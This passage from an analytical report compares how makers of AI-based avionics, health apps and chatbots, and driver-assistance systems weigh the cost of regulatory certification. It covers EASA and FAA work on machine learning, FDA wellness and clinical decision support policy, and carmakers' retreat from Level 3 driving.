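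The accident gap is therefore evidence about homebuilt flying as a whole, including the engine, the construction and the pilot's familiarity with the aircraft. We can't use it to determine whether a $1,200 G5 is more dangerous than a $2,149 one. A useful comparison would measure how often each version fails and how often a failure contributes to a crash.

### What regulators accept from learned software

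An instrument maker can take a display sold for experimental aircraft through certification because regulators already know how to assess conventional software. They are still working out how to assess neural networks.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how EASA and the FAA are approaching the certification of machine learning. EASA is writing general guidance first. It initially accepts only models trained in advance on labeled examples, in components that do not need Level A or B assurance. The FAA starts with individual projects and negotiates with each company over what evidence it must supply. It also wants to begin with models that stop learning before they enter service.

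Level C is a natural place to stop, probably because of how much testing the higher levels would need. For airliners, regulators generally expect "major" failures, the kind matched with Level C, to occur less than about once per 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing to support that, which a hundred copies of the system could complete in about four months. "Hazardous" failures, matched with Level B, should be about 100 times rarer, so the same hundred copies would need 34 years.

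A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

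EASA worries that the draft won't be ready in time for its own rules. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished model. It wants companies to measure properties such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is reasonable because process evidence is weak for neural networks. But if the regulators ask for different evidence, companies will have to certify the same product twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, warn that the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the duplication they describe would be real.

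EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still preparing its responses to the comments in September and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's latest draft guidance, from June 2026, also discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and automation that may operate without a human present, but it does not approve any system of either kind.

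Among published examples, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function has progressed furthest with the FAA. It uses a small neural network to suggest efficient altitudes, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed without putting a flight at much risk. The FAA has agreed on how Collins can show compliance, an important step that falls short of approving a finished product.

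Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named a runway overrun warning as the likely first and a traffic detector as the likely second. There is no clear public evidence that either has been approved. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said companies were exploring AI assistance for aircrews but mentioned no approved product.

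Developers can avoid some of the wait by building tools for use on the ground. According to EASA's paper, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. Ryan describes three finalists from a 2026 EASA competition. Two are ground tools, one for analyzing safety reports and one for helping engineers with certification. The third assists pilots in the cockpit but leaves the decisions to them.

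### From traffic detection to missiles

Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a camera system that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft, and applied for an STC in December 2021. Then or soon afterwards, it planned to have the system and a landing aid certified at Level C in 2023, and software that could land the aircraft in an emergency certified at Level B in 2024. The expected date for the camera system later slipped to early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*).

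In June 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. Less than two months later, news came that Destinus was buying the company. Warwick reports in *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* that Destinus makes uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers, and that its Ruta cruise missile was already in use in Ukraine.

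The sale closed in December 2025, and Gouverneur became chief military program officer. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2025) lists planned uses that include navigating without satellite signals, guiding interceptors and cruise missiles, and coordinating drone swarms. Destinus also says the purchase supports the long-term modernization of civil aviation.

The choice model predicts this when approval takes longer than expected. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reports that Daedalean had more than 150 technical specialists, who were expensive to employ while the company waited for approval. Missiles for military customers need no civil approval, so Daedalean could earn money from the same skills sooner by serving those customers.

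But the war in Ukraine also increased European demand for drones and missiles, and might have drawn Daedalean to military work even if certification had gone to plan. The traffic detector may also have had technical problems. One acquisition is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations, or to show that developers of aviation AI are generally leaving for military buyers. Collins, for example, pursued certification by choosing an easier function.

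Dynon and Daedalean moved in opposite directions, which matters for safety. Dynon gained years of experience in homebuilts with much the same product, doing the same job, that it later offered to Cessna owners. Daedalean's work on missiles may improve its cameras and its engineers' skills, but a missile's record is weak evidence of whether a traffic detector will warn a pilot about a glider in time, and the military may keep that record secret.

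## Health software sold as wellness or general-purpose products

Medical device rules depend on a product's intended use, so a health software company that wants to avoid them may only have to rewrite its advertisements, whereas an avionics company that wants to avoid certification has to find customers with a different kind of aircraft.

### How a change of claims removes the need for approval

Suppose a company has written an app that records users' moods and sleep and teaches them breathing exercises. To find out whether it needs the FDA's permission to sell the app, the company asks three questions.

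1. Is the app a medical device? It is if the company intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Read literally, this could include a treadmill, so the exemptions matter.
2. Has Congress exempted it? In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It also excluded some software that advises health professionals.
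3. Would the FDA enforce the rules? The agency leaves low-risk wellness products alone, even if some of them are technically devices. This policy also covers hardware and some products whose makers mention a disease.

A health app needs FDA clearance or approval only if it is a device, no exemption or enforcement policy covers it, and its device class requires a submission. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives examples of claims that count as general wellness claims and claims that do not.

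| Subject | Wellness claim | Medical device claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with living well with anxiety | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Weight | Helps users reach weight-loss goals | Treats obesity |
| Attention and learning | Improves concentration | A computer game that treats autism |
| Muscles | Increases muscle size | Treats muscle atrophy |

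The company could therefore stop advertising its app as a treatment for anxiety disorders, promise to help users manage stress instead, and sell the same code without seeking FDA authorization. It would give up the claim most likely to interest doctors and insurers. Changing the wording is not always enough, because the FDA also considers the user interface and what the product does. An app that tells users to change their medication is a device even if the company calls it a wellness coach.

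### The January 2026 guidance

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals about a patient's care. The agency did so without asking for public comment, as the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI, although neither document specifically mentions it.

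The wellness guidance reversed the FDA's position on a WHOOP wearable that estimates blood pressure. The agency had warned WHOOP that the product was a medical device despite its wellness claims, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension. Under the new guidance, a noninvasive sensor that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation can be a wellness product if its maker intends the readings only for wellness. The maker may not present the product as a substitute for an authorized device or use it to guide treatment, and must validate any readings that look like clinical ones.

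Products that record and analyze electrocardiograms are still devices, and so is anything that helps patients choose a dose of medicine. The policy also excludes products that pierce the skin and products whose risks need specific controls, such as lasers and products that use electrical stimulation to improve memory.

A wellness product may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a possible disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this limit to confuse consumers. It also gives companies a reason to withhold information, even though a user with a dangerous reading might act faster if the app explained the danger.

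The decision-support exemption has four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or patterns in signals such as heart rhythms. It must work with medical information. It must support a professional's decision, so a chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify. It must also explain its recommendations well enough that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

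The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a patient's risk of a particular disease. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It treats some risk scores the same way. For example, a company can sell doctors a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a standard blood test without FDA review. A program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours needs review. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it is unclear which programs between these two cases need review.

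Lawyers disagree about how much this deregulates. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* presents the changes as making existing law and policy more transparent, while Boubker (2026), in *Digital Health Policy*, describes them as relaxing restrictions. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) notes that the definition of a wellness product is unchanged but more products may now qualify. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) attributes this to a shift in what the agency considers low risk. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) expects some wearables to benefit but warns of new ambiguities.

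Much of the disagreement is about whether to look at the law or at its enforcement. The statute hasn't changed, but a company can now sell some products that the FDA would previously have challenged. In the choice model, the guidance makes selling without certification more valuable, but by less than a permanent exemption would, because the FDA could withdraw its promise not to enforce the rules.

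Smaller companies may gain most. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold heart-rate features without review. When smaller, more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products, it told them the products were medical devices.

### The AI products that go through the FDA

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,600 medical devices that use AI. Radiology has the most, and the most common route to authorization is the 510(k).

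This fits the choice model, since radiology programs tend to perform a narrow task, resemble earlier programs and produce results a radiologist can check. Radiology companies also have fewer ways to avoid review, because software that analyzes medical images cannot use the decision-support exemption.

Almost no certified medical devices use generative AI, which produces new text, speech or images. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a device that uses it. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes a borderline case, an UpDoc product cleared in 2025 that talks to patients through an AI voice agent, but the agent has a limited role. The FDA has given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, which offers faster review and more contact with the agency. Two of them interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's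 report.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers focus on tasks such as administration while they wait for the FDA to explain what evidence it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. This is her impression, but it fits Stern's finding that approval takes longer for the first device of a new type.

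Some companies make both wellness and medical products. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission. In 2026 it entered an FDA pilot with a program that combines glucose data with AI guidance and is intended to help screen for diabetes, which is a medical use.

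### Why Woebot closed

Woebot, a chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reported a trial that randomly assigned 70 students to use Woebot or read an ebook about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot group had fewer symptoms of depression, while the ebook group had not improved. The trial was small and short, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

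In 2021 the FDA gave breakthrough status to a version of Woebot for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Woebot Health meanwhile offered other versions without certification. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's products for adults, adolescents or maternal health. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025.

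Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization, according to *What happened to Woebot?* (Aguilar, 2025), a newsletter introducing his interview with her for the health news site STAT. She said this had been a problem even before the company tried to figure out how to add generative AI. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), which summarizes the interview, gives the related explanation that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

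The cost of authorization can explain why Woebot never became an approved treatment, but it can't fully explain why the app closed. The app was already on sale without approval, and there is no sign that the FDA ordered it off the market, so it probably wasn't earning enough to keep running.

Large language models may have made both routes less attractive. Woebot relied mainly on conversations its staff had written in advance, while ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, often for free. Adding a language model to Woebot might have won users back, but the company would have had to seek authorization for a kind of device the FDA had never authorized.

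FDA authorization might not have saved Woebot. According to Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026), Pear Therapeutics, the first company to get a software treatment cleared, went bankrupt in 2023 after struggling to get anyone to pay for apps priced at more than $1,000. Akili Interactive switched from prescription to over-the-counter sales after poor results in 2023 and sold its assets the following year. Darcy knows Woebot's history better than any outsider, and the FDA's requirements probably contributed to its closure, but weak demand for authorized apps could also have forced it to close.

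### General chatbots used for the same purpose

A person who used Woebot to talk about anxiety can ask ChatGPT or Claude for similar help. The FDA doesn't review these chatbots, because their developers offer them as general assistants, not treatments. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. He also warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

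The intended-use rule therefore put a heavier burden on Woebot, whose maker wanted to show that it could treat depression, than on general chatbots with far more users. But if the FDA had to review every product that people use for their health, it might have to review search engines and diary apps.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants Congress to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions and to require FDA review of any that do, according to Medical Economics. A disclaimer would not be enough to avoid review. The need for review would therefore depend on what a chatbot does rather than what its maker claims, but the rule would be hard to apply because a chatbot can move from small talk to something close to therapy within one conversation.

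General AI developers have also moved further into health. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion article, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic announced health features within days of the January guidance. OpenAI's features let users connect their health data to ChatGPT, and Anthropic's let Claude summarize medical histories and explain test results. The companies must have been working on these features before the guidance appeared, so the guidance can't have prompted the work, though it may have made them more comfortable about launching.

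Reason also praises Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions for $4. The FDA has not intervened, largely because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. The low price benefits patients, but it does not indicate how often the service renews a prescription that a doctor would have stopped.

### Benefits and harms of unapproved chatbots

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Users with depression reported about half as many symptoms on average as they had before the trial, a larger improvement than in the waiting-list group.

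Comparing Therabot with a waiting list shows whether it is better than no new treatment, which matters for people who can't find or afford a therapist. But researchers monitored the conversations and could step in when the chatbot made a mistake, so the result is weaker evidence about a general chatbot that nobody supervises.

People who ask a chatbot about a physical illness may not benefit from what it knows. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the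 control group, partly because they left out important details or missed the right answer among several suggestions. Today's models are much stronger and may ask better questions, but testing a model alone can still overstate how much it helps people.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with a message that mentioned just having lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were tall. Some chatbots answered the question without recognizing a possible suicide risk. The test shows that chatbots can fail in this dangerous way, but it does not measure how often they do so in real conversations or how often someone is harmed as a result.

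Joe Braidwood shut down his AI therapy app, Yara AI, after concluding that such chatbots were too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). His judgment carries some weight because he had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion. But it is one person's judgment, and he had not measured how many users a chatbot helps or harms.

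These studies don't show whether unapproved chatbots do more good than harm overall. A useful study would compare chatbot users with similar people who had the same problems but didn't use one. Injury reports can't replace such a study. Under its wellness policy, the FDA doesn't expect makers of wellness products to seek review before sale or to file the injury reports required of device companies, and developers of general chatbots don't have to file them either. News coverage is also a poor substitute, because journalists report suicides that follow chatbot conversations but not benefits such as better sleep.

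### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The agency asked 26 questions, including how to test a device when people can type anything into it. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA accepts that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample.

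The FDA suggests rating the risk of each software function by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). The levels rise from giving information to recommending an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A program that explains cholesterol results would face less scrutiny than one that adjusts insulin doses by itself.

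The FDA would then assess a device somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the device would first undergo standard tests of medical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then check how it performs in practice, for example with people playing patients, or by running it alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment. The study by Bean and colleagues is a good reason to require this second step, as long as ordinary users take part.

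The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could reduce the cost and delay of certification. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to follow through. She also criticizes the paper for not discussing how developers should decide what performance is good enough. Until they know that, they can't estimate how much testing they need.

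Many device makers will build on a model from another company and may know little about how it works. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential information about their models, which the agency could consult when reviewing a device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorize the model for medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The arrangement could save small companies work, but a model developer has little reason to take part unless device makers are important customers.

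The FDA had received hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and companies by the October deadline, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups wanted developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argued that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Making developers responsible would also protect the providers. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk.

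In an earlier round of comments, stakeholders disagreed about whether the FDA needs new rules. The device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its review routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Access before authorization

The FDA is already testing the trade between earlier access and later evidence. Its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot lets selected companies offer a device before the agency has authorized it for that use. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms:

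- The company must be based in the United States, and its device must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients.
- Clinicians must supervise the patients' treatment.
- The exemption applies only within ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing certain chronic conditions.
- The company must collect and report data on how the device performs, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization later.

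Companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and review by an ethics board. The agency plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* named Dexcom as the first participant on July 22, 2026, and stated that the agency had not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot work for their intended uses. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists three more participants as of August 21.

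| Company | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose data combined with AI guidance | Help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Limbic | AI voice agent that delivers therapy by phone | Treat depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | Phone app used alongside therapy or medication | Help adults with moderate depression or anxiety |
| Cadence | Software that helps clinicians adjust medication | Manage high blood pressure |

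Limbic's product is the closest to Woebot. Its agent holds 20-minute therapy sessions with clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. A pilot like TEMPO might have helped Woebot, which closed about five months before the FDA announced the program. TEMPO lets companies earn revenue sooner and, through Medicare, might solve the payment problem that ruined Pear.

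The FDA asks companies applying to the pilot for performance goals and a plan for analyzing the results, but its published list does not mention a control group. People often seek help for depression when they feel worst, and many would improve without treatment, so results from Limbic's patients alone could make the therapy look more effective than it is. Limbic could get a fairer comparison by randomly choosing some patients to start a few weeks later.

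## Driver assistance in place of automated driving

A carmaker can get lighter requirements by telling the driver to keep watching the road, much as a health software company can avoid the device rules by limiting its claims. The system then counts as Level 2 driver assistance instead of Level 3 automated driving, and the driver is responsible for its mistakes. Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew from Level 3 in 2025 and 2026, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW have turned to Level 2 systems that do more and cost less.

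### What changes when the driver may look away

Suppose a car's power steering fails on a motorway. At Level 2 the driver is watching the road and can take over at once. At Level 3 the driver may be reading email, so the car has to keep steering until the driver responds. It therefore needs backup steering, and for the same reason it needs backup brakes and power. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, these backups are the main thing Mercedes would have to add to turn its current Level 2 system into a Level 3 one.

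Handing control back to the driver is harder at higher speeds. If a driver needs 10 seconds to put down a phone and take the wheel, the car travels about 170 meters in that time at 60 km/h and 360 meters at 130 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is nearly five times as long at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h, and the sensors have to detect a stopped truck from much farther away.

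The maker of a Level 3 system also has more to prove. Suppose a Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and the driver catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. The driver then misses one about once every million miles. To match that rate without the driver's help, a Level 3 system could make only one dangerous mistake per million miles. By the 3/n rule, the maker would need 3 million failure-free miles to show that, 1,000 times as many as for the Level 2 system.

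The Level 2 calculation works only if drivers catch nearly every mistake. That becomes less likely as the system improves, because a driver who has seen no errors for months has little reason to keep watching.

Manufacturers also face less liability at Level 2. The market analysts S&P Global point out that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. A person injured by a Level 2 car can still sue its manufacturer over a defect.

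| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| UN approval rule | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157, plus a change to each country's traffic law |
| Backup if a part fails | The driver | Second systems for steering, braking and power |
| What the maker has to show | The car is safe with an attentive driver | The system is safe until the driver takes over |
| Who answers for the driving | The driver | The maker |

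In countries that apply the UN rules, a carmaker that drops to Level 2 still needs certification. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, has its own provisions on approval, validation and audits (UNECE, 2024). But a Level 2 approval can be used in many more countries than a Level 3 approval. BMW can use its Level 2 approval in 60 countries, while S&P Global says few countries have written the Level 3 rule into national law, and gives Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples. In the United States neither level needs federal approval, but carmakers with Level 3 systems have to deal with each state separately.

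### Three carmakers withdraw

Stellantis, which makes Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat cars, announced a Level 3 system called AutoDrive and shelved it in 2025 before any customer could use it. S&P Global attributes the decision to high cost, the complexity of validation and limited interest from buyers.

Mercedes followed in January 2026, when it left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, by day, in good weather and at up to 40 mph. A Mercedes spokesman said the company didn't want to offer a system with so little benefit to customers when a much better one was two or three years away. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the American regulatory environment.

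BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series in the spring, two years after introducing it. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March that demand for Level 3 was too weak to make it profitable. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, the Level 3 option cost €6,000, and BMW was expected to charge about €1,450 for its Level 2 replacement, the same price as in the iX3.

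| | Level 3 system | Price | Level 2 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot: up to 40 mph in the US, 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany | $2,500 a year in the US, plus hardware | MB.Drive Assist Pro: drives from door to door, including city streets, under supervision |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3: motorways only, up to 60 km/h (37 mph) | €6,000 | Motorway and City Assistant: hands-free on motorways up to 130 km/h (81 mph), about €1,450 |

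Mercedes will give selected Californians early access to the replacement in December 2026 and release it in the rest of the country in spring 2027, Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. A companion feature will allow hands-free driving on approved highways at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

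### How much of this was assurance cost?

The €4,550 difference between BMW's two prices doesn't measure the cost of assurance, because it also reflects lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), extra computing power, backup systems, the risk of paying for crashes and the price BMW thought buyers would accept. The backup brakes aren't strictly assurance, because a careful company would fit them even if nobody asked for evidence of safety.

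Lidar was expensive, and Mercedes had trouble getting it. Dnistran reports that Mercedes ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar in 2024 because Luminar had not met the terms. But it is unclear how much Mercedes saves on lidar at Level 2, because Dnistran lists only cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors for the new system, while WardsAuto reports that it includes a lidar sensor. The two reports may describe different models.

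The system's limited usefulness is probably a better explanation. A BMW buyer who spent 50 hours a year in slow motorway traffic and kept the car for four years would have paid €30 for each hour of reading email. The cheaper Level 2 system doesn't allow reading, but it helps on the whole motorway journey.

Assurance cost may still have played a part, because a system that only works in traffic jams is easier to prove safe. UN rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h with automated lane changes, and Germany has adopted them. Yet BMW kept its system's limit at 60 km/h and Mercedes went no higher than 95. Something other than the legal speed limit held them back, whether the cost of building a faster system, the cost of proving it safe, or doubts that enough people would buy it. Neither company has published figures that show how much each of these mattered.

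Mercedes still expects a market for Level 3. It is developing a system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing driverless S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better computers to make future Level 3 systems more viable, but forecasts that advanced Level 2 systems will spread much faster until at least 2030. If Mercedes returns to Level 3, cheaper hardware and a more useful product could explain the decision even if the cost of assurance has not changed.

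### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla sells its most capable software for private cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as a Level 2 system. It can follow a route, change lanes and park. About 2.88 million Teslas had the software when NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2025. Staying at Level 2 has let Tesla earn money from the software and collect data on a scale that no Level 3 system has approached.

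NHTSA opened that investigation after reports of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report carried in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A year earlier it had begun investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes where it suspected driver assistance was in use. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance was on when one of its cars crossed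 a highway median and killed a man.

A system can be on during a crash without having caused it. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case in which the driver had overridden the software. We also can't calculate a crash rate from NHTSA's reports, because they don't include how far the cars drove with the system on, and some incidents go unreported.

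Tesla claims that its system is ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Two US senators asked NHTSA in June to examine the company's crash statistics, as Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports. If the claim were about deaths, Tesla would need about 2.75 billion miles without a death to support it under the 3/n rule. A fleet of 2.88 million cars could cover that distance with each car driving less than 1,000 miles, so Tesla probably has enough mileage.

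The crash record of Tesla's driver-assistance system needs a fair comparison, because drivers may use the system more on easy roads and Teslas are newer than the average American car. Drivers also step in before many mistakes become crashes, so even an excellent record would show only that the car and driver are safe together. It wouldn't show how the software would perform alone, which is what a Level 3 manufacturer has to prove.

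The driver is also the weakest part of the Level 2 safety argument. In September a Democratic member of Congress urged the government to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). A Level 3 car would have backup systems for a driver who has stopped paying attention, though the driver must still be awake. It is unknown whether an excellent Level 2 system is safer than a limited Level 3 one, because the Level 3 fleets were too small to compare.

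### The comma.ai kit

In 2016 the start-up comma.ai planned to sell a $999 kit, the Comma One, that would keep certain Honda and Acura models in their lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. California's vehicle agency had already told its founder, George Hotz, to stop. Hotz replied that the state's rules didn't apply because the driver had to monitor the system constantly, which is the argument for treating a product as Level 2.

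NHTSA then wrote to the company on October 27, demanding information about the device and warning that it could ban sales if it found a defect. Hotz responded by cancelling the product the next day, complaining about "dealing with regulators and lawyers", according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). The kit had needed no federal approval, and NHTSA had not yet found anything wrong with it.

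On November 30, comma.ai published the software, openpilot, for free, along with plans for building the hardware. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, reported that within half a day people were adapting the code to other cars, including older Teslas. NHTSA, which had been able to question one company about one product, now faced hobbyists who were building their own versions.

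Korosec describes the release as a way both to avoid regulators and to improve the software faster. Hotz also wanted driving data, and said that 100 home-built kits would give comma.ai the largest self-driving network after Tesla's. The company might therefore have released the software eventually even without NHTSA's letter, but the timing suggests that the letter at least hurried the decision. It is less clear whether answering NHTSA would have been expensive or whether comma.ai had little evidence to send.

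The company later went back to selling hardware. It now sells a dashboard device onto which buyers download openpilot, and the software works with hundreds of car models. In 2020 the magazine Consumer Reports rated an earlier version of the device above the assistance systems of Tesla and Cadillac. The rating favors the product but doesn't measure how often its users crash.

### Why robotaxi operators accept the burden

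A taxi company gains little from Level 2 because it still has to pay the driver. If a taxi works 12 hours a day and its driver costs $20 an hour, removing the driver saves about $88,000 a year. Remote staff, cleaning and maintenance use up part of that saving, but the rest is still far more than a private buyer will pay for a feature that lets them read email in a traffic jam. In the choice model, the robotaxi operator has a high Rc and almost no Ru, so it can justify years of testing that would not be worthwhile for an optional extra on a sedan.

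This is why Waymo has spent years accumulating driverless miles while Mercedes and BMW have retreated. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a vehicle that needed an exemption from federal standards. It got one in summer 2026, clearing the way for paid rides. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035.

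Tesla has also moved into this market, but Techdirt reports that it deployed the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin without going through the exemption process that Zoox used, and that NHTSA is now investigating the vehicle. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". If the Cybercab meets every existing standard, Tesla didn't need an exemption.

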